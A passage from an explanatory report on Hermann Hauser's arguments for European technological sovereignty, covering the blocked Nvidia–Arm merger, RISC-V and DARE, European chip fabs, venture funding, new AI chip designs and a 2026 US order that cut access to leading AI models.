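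The CMA raised the same concern about Arm's neutrality as Hauser and assessed it market by market. Nvidia could refuse to license Arm's designs to rivals, charge them more, or give them worse versions or later access. It could also make its graphics processors work better with its own Arm-based chips than with other companies'. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, so customers would have had a strong reason to buy its Arm-based chips too. The CMA expected Nvidia to gain more from disadvantaging rivals than it would lose in licence income. It found a realistic prospect of harm in data centres, cars, games consoles and high-performance connected devices.

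Nvidia argued that the merger would help Arm compete with Intel and AMD, but the CMA found no verifiable evidence for this. Nvidia also offered to give all licensees equal access, overseen by an independent monitor. The CMA rejected the offer, partly because competitors couldn't see each other's contracts and would struggle to prove that Nvidia had treated them worse.

The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 27 October 2021. Its press release, *Mergers* (2021), lists much the same markets and adds PCs. On 2 December the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to stop the deal, by four votes to none. The FTC pointed out that customers tell Arm about unreleased products because Arm isn't a rival chipmaker, and it expected them to stop trusting Arm if Nvidia could see that information. An American agency was therefore trying to stop an American company from acquiring what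 Hauser called Britain's most powerful trade weapon, but this is weak evidence about US export policy, which the FTC does not make.

Only Britain cited national security. On 16 November 2021 Dowden's successor ordered a second, longer investigation. The decision letter, DCMS's *Proposed acquisition of Arm Ltd by NVIDIA Corporation* (2021), lists five risks. Three of them, including a weaker incentive to make products secure, follow from reduced competition. The fourth is that foreign regulators might force changes at Arm's subsidiaries. The fifth is that Britain might lose autonomy over defence and security systems that use Arm's technology. This last risk is the closest to Hauser's argument, but it is much narrower than his claims about trade and vassalage. None of the three authorities relied on jobs, and British law allowed the minister to consider only competition and national security.

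It is hard to tell how much Hauser influenced the outcome. Reaction reported that more than 2,000 people had signed his letter. The CMA received six submissions on national security, one of which called Arm Britain's "sole remaining bargaining chip in the struggle for Technology Sovereignty". The wording is very close to Hauser's, but the CMA doesn't name the author and took no position on the claim. Its competition findings were based on detailed evidence from Arm's customers and Nvidia's rivals, who would probably have objected without him.

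Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022, citing "significant regulatory challenges". Nvidia's share price had risen so much that the deal was by then worth $66 billion, according to fDi Intelligence. Rene Haas replaced Segars as Arm's chief executive.

### Arm without Nvidia

Several of the consequences Hauser feared from a sale to Nvidia came about even though the sale failed. In March 2022 Arm said it would cut up to 15% of its staff, mostly in Britain and the United States. By 2026 it had grown again, to about 9,600 employees worldwide.

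SoftBank listed Arm on Nasdaq in September 2023, although the British government had lobbied for London. Hauser had proposed a London listing in 2020, but in 2024 he told Sifted that there had been "no alternative to NASDAQ", because neither London nor Euronext could handle "a $55bn offering". The whole company was valued at that figure, but SoftBank sold only about a tenth of the shares, for $4.87 billion. In the same interview, Hauser said that European exchanges could manage flotations of a few billion dollars. New York may still have offered a better price. The listing did little to make Arm independent, since SoftBank owns 86% of it in 2026 and Son is its chairman.

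American export law also applied to some of Arm's sales to China, even though Arm had no American owner. In its 2023 prospectus, Arm told investors that its most powerful server designs needed export licences for China under both American and British rules.

Arm's neutrality has suffered most. In 2022 Arm sued Qualcomm, one of its largest customers, over the licences of a start-up that Qualcomm had bought, and it later threatened to cancel Qualcomm's own licence. Hauser had told Tugendhat that SoftBank, as a financial investor, had no problem with Arm's neutrality, but in 2025 SoftBank bought Ampere, an American maker of Arm-based server processors that competes with Arm's customers.

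In 2026 Arm began to sell a finished chip, with Meta as the first customer, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Arm CEO Rene Haas About Selling Chips*. This gives Arm the conflict of interest that the authorities had feared in Nvidia's case. Arm decides what its licensees may use and when, knows about their plans, and now competes with some of them. The danger is smaller than it would have been under Nvidia, because Arm has no dominant graphics processor to sell alongside its chip. But Arm did not need approval to start making its own product, whereas the authorities could stop Nvidia because its merger required approval.

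### RISC-V, the open alternative

The Japan Times argued in 2022 that Nvidia's bid also encouraged companies and governments to look for an alternative to Arm. The main candidate was RISC-V, an instruction set that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed and made free to use. Hauser has made no confirmed public statement about RISC-V, so it is unclear whether he thinks it would reduce Europe's dependence.

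RISC-V is a published specification, and designers may add their own instructions to it. No owner can raise the price, refuse a licence or sell the instruction set to a competitor, so RISC-V's users could not face a takeover like the one Nvidia attempted with Arm in 2020.

However, RISC-V is a standard and doesn't provide a processor. Its chief executive, Andrea Gallo, says in *RISC-V CEO Interview on ISO Standardization, AI Matrix Extensions* (2026) that companies share the standard but may keep their designs private. A chipmaker must still design its own processor or license one, and the owner of a licensed design can refuse to license it or raise the price, just as Arm can. The chipmaker also needs the same design software and fabs as everyone else.

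Existing software is another obstacle. In 2021 the CMA considered RISC-V only a weak constraint on Arm, partly because switching was so hard. The software gap has since narrowed. In 2022 Nvidia considered moving CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on its graphics processors, to RISC-V, but the standard was not mature enough. Nvidia began the work after RISC-V's members agreed on RVA23, a fixed set of features that software can rely on. One of its engineers told RISC-V International, the association that maintains the standard, that the work was "getting very, very close". Liang and Chen report in *Qualcomm, Google bet big on RISC-V for AI dominance* that Qualcomm and Google are also investing in RISC-V.

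The association used to have its legal seat in Delaware. In 2019 it announced a move to Switzerland because members feared that American trade policy might disrupt their work, although the US government had imposed no restrictions on the association. Its chief executive at the time said members would be "a lot more comfortable" with a seat outside the United States. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and ZTE were among its leading members by 2022.

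The Next Platform credits RISC-V's Swiss base with keeping it beyond American export control. The fact that the standard is published probably matters more, because American export rules generally don't cover technology that anyone can read. The US government could still forbid American companies to work on the standard with Chinese ones, as some members of Congress proposed in 2023. It can also restrict exports of finished RISC-V chips, as it can with any other chip.

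### DARE

The EU has chosen RISC-V for its latest attempt to produce its own supercomputer processors. An earlier programme supported SiPearl, a French company that designs a server processor with Arm's technology, but most European supercomputers still run on chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

The new project, Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe (DARE), began in 2025 with 38 partners under the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. It is to develop three chips:

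- a general-purpose processor, from Codasip of Germany;
- an accelerator for the long rows of numbers in scientific calculations, from Openchip of Spain;
- a chip for running trained AI models, from Axelera AI of the Netherlands.

The first phase of DARE has a budget of €240 million over three years, half from EU countries and half from the EU's supercomputing programme. That is €80 million a year for three chips, compared with Arm's revenue of $4.9 billion in its 2026 financial year. Hauser's proposed stake in Arm would have cost more than four times DARE's first-phase budget, though the government would have owned valuable shares in return. The Next Platform doubts the money is enough and notes that DARE does not cover the networking chips that connect processors in a supercomputer.

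DARE would let its users do without Arm and, for some tasks, without Nvidia. They would still depend on suppliers outside Europe, because the designers expect to use TSMC's most advanced factories in Taiwan and will almost certainly need American design software. The chips are meant for supercomputers due between 2028 and 2030. The project's first phase should run until early 2028, but it is unclear how close any of the three chips was to production in late 2026.

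## Chip factories, growth capital and AI: his proposals against the record

While regulators were examining Nvidia's bid for Arm, Hauser was also arguing for new chip factories. He called the state of European chipmaking "bad" in an undated Tech Monitor interview, which was probably from about May 2021, judging by the events it mentions. Only TSMC and Samsung could then make five-nanometre chips, the most advanced on sale, and he thought Europe had to persuade one of them to build a factory there, as America was doing. Europe's share of world chip production had fallen from 44% in 1990 to about 9% in 2020, according to Boston Consulting Group figures in the article.

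Risto Puhakka, president of the market research firm VLSIresearch, disagreed. "TSMC is not necessary for Europe to be successful in semiconductors," he said. He would have put public money first into Infineon, STMicroelectronics and NXP, Europe's three large chipmakers. They are strong in chips for cars and in power electronics, which made up about a quarter of the world market.

TSMC did come to Europe, but to make the kind of chip Puhakka had in mind. In August 2024 it began building a fab in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP, which own 10% each. Germany is contributing up to €5 billion. The plant will make 28- to 12-nanometre chips, which suit cars and industrial machines. Europe will still have to import the five-nanometre chips that worried Hauser.

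| Site | Companies | Planned investment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresden, Germany | TSMC with Bosch, Infineon and NXP | Over €10bn | Construction began in 2024; production due by the end of 2027 |
| Dresden, Germany | Infineon | €5bn | Construction began in 2023; production due from 2026 |
| Leixlip, Ireland | Intel | €17bn | In production since 2023 |
| Magdeburg, Germany | Intel | €30bn | Intel cancelled it in July 2025 |
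| Crolles, France | STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries | About €7.5bn | Stalled |
| Ensdorf, Germany | Wolfspeed and ZF | About €2.75bn | Wolfspeed shelved it in 2024 |

Intel's Irish fab is the most advanced in Europe and uses extreme-ultraviolet light, but it has an American owner and mainly makes Intel's own processors.

The EU wants 20% of world chip production, by value, by 2030. It will almost certainly miss this target. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast a rise from 9.8% in 2022 to 11.7% in 2030, and the Commission made that forecast before Intel abandoned its planned factory in Magdeburg.

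One reason is that Brussels controls little of the money. The European Chips Act of 2023 was meant to stimulate €43 billion of public investment, but Bruegel explains that the Commission is responsible for only €4.5 billion and that national governments decide on aid for fabs. By Bruegel's count, those governments had won approval for €13.75 billion. The United States had awarded $33.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans by January 2025. The other problem is demand for the newest chips, which Europe's carmakers and machine builders mostly don't need. Intel's chief executive blamed the Magdeburg cancellation mainly on a lack of customer commitments. Hauser's proposal would have faced the same difficulty, whatever the size of the subsidy.

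### Bruegel's case for indispensability

Bruegel concludes that Europe should stop trying to reproduce the whole chip supply chain. Leading-edge fabs need suppliers that Asia has built up over decades and a small pool of engineers with unwritten know-how. Taiwan and South Korea have little reason to share either.

A fab in Europe may not even give Europe control. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, makes wafers in Hamburg and ships them to Dongguan in China for cutting and packaging. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government froze Nexperia's assets because the company was moving know-how to China. Beijing then blocked exports of the finished chips to the EU, European carmakers panicked, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention. Four years earlier, Alan Priestley of the research firm Gartner had warned in the Tech Monitor article that a new European fab's output would go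 to Asia for assembly.

Bruegel would rather Europe control a few things that other countries cannot do without. ASML's lithography machines are the main example. American controls on such machines work only if the Dutch cooperate, which gives Europe a say. Europe could also threaten to retaliate if another country cut it off, and its customers would have their own commercial reasons to keep it supplied. Hauser's three-question test leaves out this bargaining power.

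But being indispensable also attracts pressure. The US government has repeatedly lobbied the Dutch government over ASML, and a bill in Congress would ban the company from selling lithography systems to China, which accounted for 33% of its sales in 2025. ASML's dependence on light sources from San Diego makes it hard for the Dutch to refuse. Bruegel suggests coordinating export controls across the EU so that no country faces such pressure alone, though it admits that national services hold the necessary intelligence.

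Hauser may have moved closer to this position since 2021. His podcast with ESMT Berlin covered "the illusion of self-sufficiency", though the hosts may have chosen that phrase.

### Growth capital

Hauser thinks Europe is good at starting technology companies but bad at keeping them. At the South by Southwest festival in London in June 2026, he said he had been involved in 12 unicorns, start-ups that reach a value of $1 billion, and "every one of them ended up in the US", Computer Weekly reported.

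This claim is too sweeping. The article does not list the 12, but he backed Graphcore, which investors valued at more than $2 billion in 2020. SoftBank of Japan bought it in 2024, and its headquarters are still in Bristol. Arm, if he counts it, is American only by its stock listing. The general pattern is real, though, and earlier sales of his companies to Illumina and Nvidia fit it.

He also said that British fund managers had laughed at the chance to buy Arm shares at a valuation of $50 billion, because they could not imagine a European company growing from there. He put Arm's value at $410 billion when he spoke, about eight times as much. No account from the fund managers has come to light. Their refusal cost their clients a great deal of money but had little effect on who controls Arm, because SoftBank kept most of the shares.

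Hauser attributes the exodus to a lack of large funding rounds and experienced managers in Europe. He told Sifted in 2024 that a European start-up needs hundreds of millions of dollars in one funding round to win worldwide. The article cites European Investment Bank data showing that ten-year-old growth companies based in San Francisco have raised nearly $500 million on average, compared with less than $300 million for those based in Europe. Hauser said that a start-up in Silicon Valley can recruit someone who already runs a billion-dollar division of Apple or Google. At the festival he added that managers at companies like Rolls-Royce or Mercedes would not consider a start-up, and that if they did, their notice periods would delay them by six months or a year.

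Hauser welcomed the Scale-Up Europe Fund, which the European Commission announced in 2025 as a joint effort with private investors. He described it as Europe's largest fund for deep tech, meaning companies built on new science or engineering. Its initial target was €5 billion, and Hauser said the ambition was to expand it to €20 billion, "and maybe eventually €100bn". It is unclear how much the fund had raised or invested by late 2026, or whether anyone has committed to the larger figures.

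At €200 million per company, €5 billion would cover 25 investments. An investment of that size could make a substantial difference to a maker of chips or quantum computers. It would do much less for a company trying to build the most advanced AI models against competitors like the American company Anthropic, which raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025. A growth fund alone would also not keep companies in Europe, because its private investors will eventually want to sell, and the highest bidder may be American.

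Hauser also claimed at the festival that European venture capital now gives better returns than American for the first time in history. Computer Weekly reports no figures, period or source for this. The choice of period matters because venture funds usually run for about ten years, and until a fund sells its companies, its returns are based largely on estimated values. A stronger dollar or a few very successful companies can also reverse the ranking. Hauser raises money for European venture funds, so he has an interest in the claim, and it needs better evidence than his word. Even if it is true, part of the return may come from selling companies to American buyers, which he wants to prevent.

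### The CNBC interview and new kinds of AI chip

Hauser was optimistic about AI in his August 2026 interview with CNBC. According to TNW, he expects it to create more value than probably any earlier technology revolution, but with a "rollercoaster" on the way. He said some valuations had "clearly gotten ahead of themselves" and pointed to circular financing, in which a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then buys its chips. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic had enough capital to survive a crash. If so, a crash might leave Europe more dependent on them, because smaller European competitors have less cash.

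Hauser wants Europe to remain a partner of the United States without becoming its "technology colony". He said European companies have the skill to compete with American and Chinese ones, and in-memory and photonic computing might give them an opportunity to do so.

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying stored numbers, called weights, by numbers that represent the input, and adding up the results. An ordinary chip fetches the weights from memory, which can take far more energy than the multiplication. In-memory computing does the calculation where the weights are stored. In the analogue version, each memory cell holds a weight as an electrical conductance and receives the input as a voltage. The current through the cell is the product of the two, and the currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire. But small differences between cells cause errors, and converting the current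 back into digital numbers uses some of the energy saved. Digital versions avoid those errors by putting arithmetic circuits next to the memory cells, which takes more space.

Photonics can mean optical links, which carry data between chips as light and lose less energy than copper wires over the same distance. It can also mean processors that calculate with light, for instance by dimming a beam in proportion to a weight. These processors are harder to build because memory and most other parts of the computer remain electronic, so signals have to be converted between light and electricity.

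Axelera AI, the Dutch member of the DARE project, already sells chips that use digital in-memory computing. Its first product uses a 12-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC's Dresden plant will offer, so Europe could make some chips of this kind itself. Kastrup (2026) argues for this route in *Europe's sovereign AI future doesn't need cutting-edge chip manufacturing*, and says Europe should compete on efficiency instead of scale. He founded Euclyd, a Dutch AI-chip company, so he has an interest too. In *Future computing power for AI requires vision and collaboration* (2026), the Dutch research organisation TNO also sees an opportunity in more efficient computing, especially where land and electricity are scarce.

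Hauser's comparison with Arm's rise is optimistic, because newcomers in AI face a harder task. Arm grew up in mobile phones, a market that Intel did not dominate, whereas AI data centres are Nvidia's main business. Nvidia can also afford to buy into new technologies. TNW reports that Nvidia spent $6.5 billion on photonics companies in three months. A European challenger would also need American design software and would have to persuade programmers to switch from Nvidia's software.

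### The three questions applied to AI

Hauser does not appear to have applied his test to AI in public, so the answers here are not his.

For the most advanced models, Europe fails the first question. France's Mistral makes capable models, but the strongest ones on the market in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies are American, so having three suppliers is not enough to pass the second question. China offers a partial alternative. Its best models are some months behind, but several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a European company can download a model and run it on its own computers. No government can take that copy back, though Beijing could stop the release of later models. Europe therefore has a fallback for tasks where a model a few months old is good enough, but these may not include cyber defence, because an attacker may have the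 newest model.

The third question was whether access is guaranteed for more than five years, and events in June 2026 showed clearly that it is not. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It restored them on 1 July.

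European users therefore lost two leading models for 19 days. How many organisations were affected, and what it cost them, is unclear. Users could still turn to other suppliers, but on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the US government (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The same government had led two competing suppliers to restrict access within two weeks.

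The order was not coercion in Hauser's sense, since Washington asked Europe for nothing in return. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary and said it was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon that users could get round a model's safeguards. The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that export rules fit the case badly, partly because the Commerce Department had scrapped the rule that would have put model weights on its control list. Customers lost access before any court could consider the question.

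A future order could be worse for Europeans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Such controls would let a company cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans. The government would then face much less pressure at home to back down. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also notes that the administration has not published the framework now in force for advanced models, and that it is unclear whether companies may share those models with foreign governments.

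AI chips fail the test more clearly. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom are American, and turning to Huawei is risky because the US Commerce Department warned in 2025 that using its AI chips could break US export rules. The Commission has signed letters of intent with American companies to secure chips for its planned AI data centres, but these do little to satisfy the third question, because a company cannot promise that its government will grant an export licence. The practical danger is still smaller than with models, because installed chips keep working.

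### The EU package and sovereign compute

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a package of laws on technological sovereignty. It includes a second Chips Act and would restrict American cloud companies from handling sensitive government data, TNW reports. The package is also meant to speed up the building of data centres and cloud services, according to *Europa hinkt beim Ausbau von KI-Infrastruktur hinterher* (Obinger, Austrian Economic Chamber, 2026).

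The EU hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States almost 75%, according to Epoch AI figures in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI data centres in Europe*. These figures overstate Europe's position because they are based on where the computers are, not who owns them. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to reach 15% by 2030, as reported in Stanciuc's *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (2026). That would mean tripling its share while American companies keep building.

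The EU's main project is a set of AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models. In *EU plans for AI (giga)factories*, Kyosovska and Renda (2025) ask whether they will become centres of innovation or "cathedrals in the desert". They examine where the EU is putting its sites and what kind of AI is likely to run there.

Britain has a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which includes £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and support for British chip start-ups, according to RCR Wireless' *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026). Private companies have promised more. AMD has committed up to £2 billion over five years, and Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has committed about £1.7 billion to expand its British capacity to 65 megawatts by 2027, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. Not all of this is sovereign compute, meaning capacity that Britain controls.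 ITPro's *Can the UK achieve AI sovereignty?* points out that much of what the large American cloud companies build in Britain will be available only to their own customers.

Hauser has made no confirmed public statement about sovereign compute. The ESMT Berlin podcast covers data centres and their energy needs, but its topic list then turns to quantum computers and other new ways of computing. He mostly wants Europe to finance and keep its companies, while the EU and British plans put much of their money into data centres full of imported chips. Those data centres would still have helped in June 2026, because a European one with downloaded models could have kept running through the American order, though with weaker models than the ones Anthropic had withdrawn.

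Others now make Hauser's argument about being cut off, though there is no sign that any of them took it from him. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, warned in September 2026 that the gap in computing capacity could be used as a bargaining chip against Europe (Stan, *Lagarde*, 2026). George Williamson, head of Britain's Alan Turing Institute, said the country needs its own AI for the same reason (Stan, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, 2026). In November the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called digital sovereignty in AI "a truly existential question" (Stanciuc, *Chancellor Friedrich Merz says Germany and Europe must build their own AI*, 2026).

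Chip design software, the dependency he has stressed since 2021, gets far less public money than data centres. In September 2026 the German and Dutch innovation agencies launched a €40 million programme to use AI to cut chip design time from years to weeks, according to Tech.eu's *SPRIND and NADI launch €40M challenge to reinvent European chip design* (2026). Kleinhans's figures imply that the three leading design-software companies spent more than $3 billion on research in 2021.
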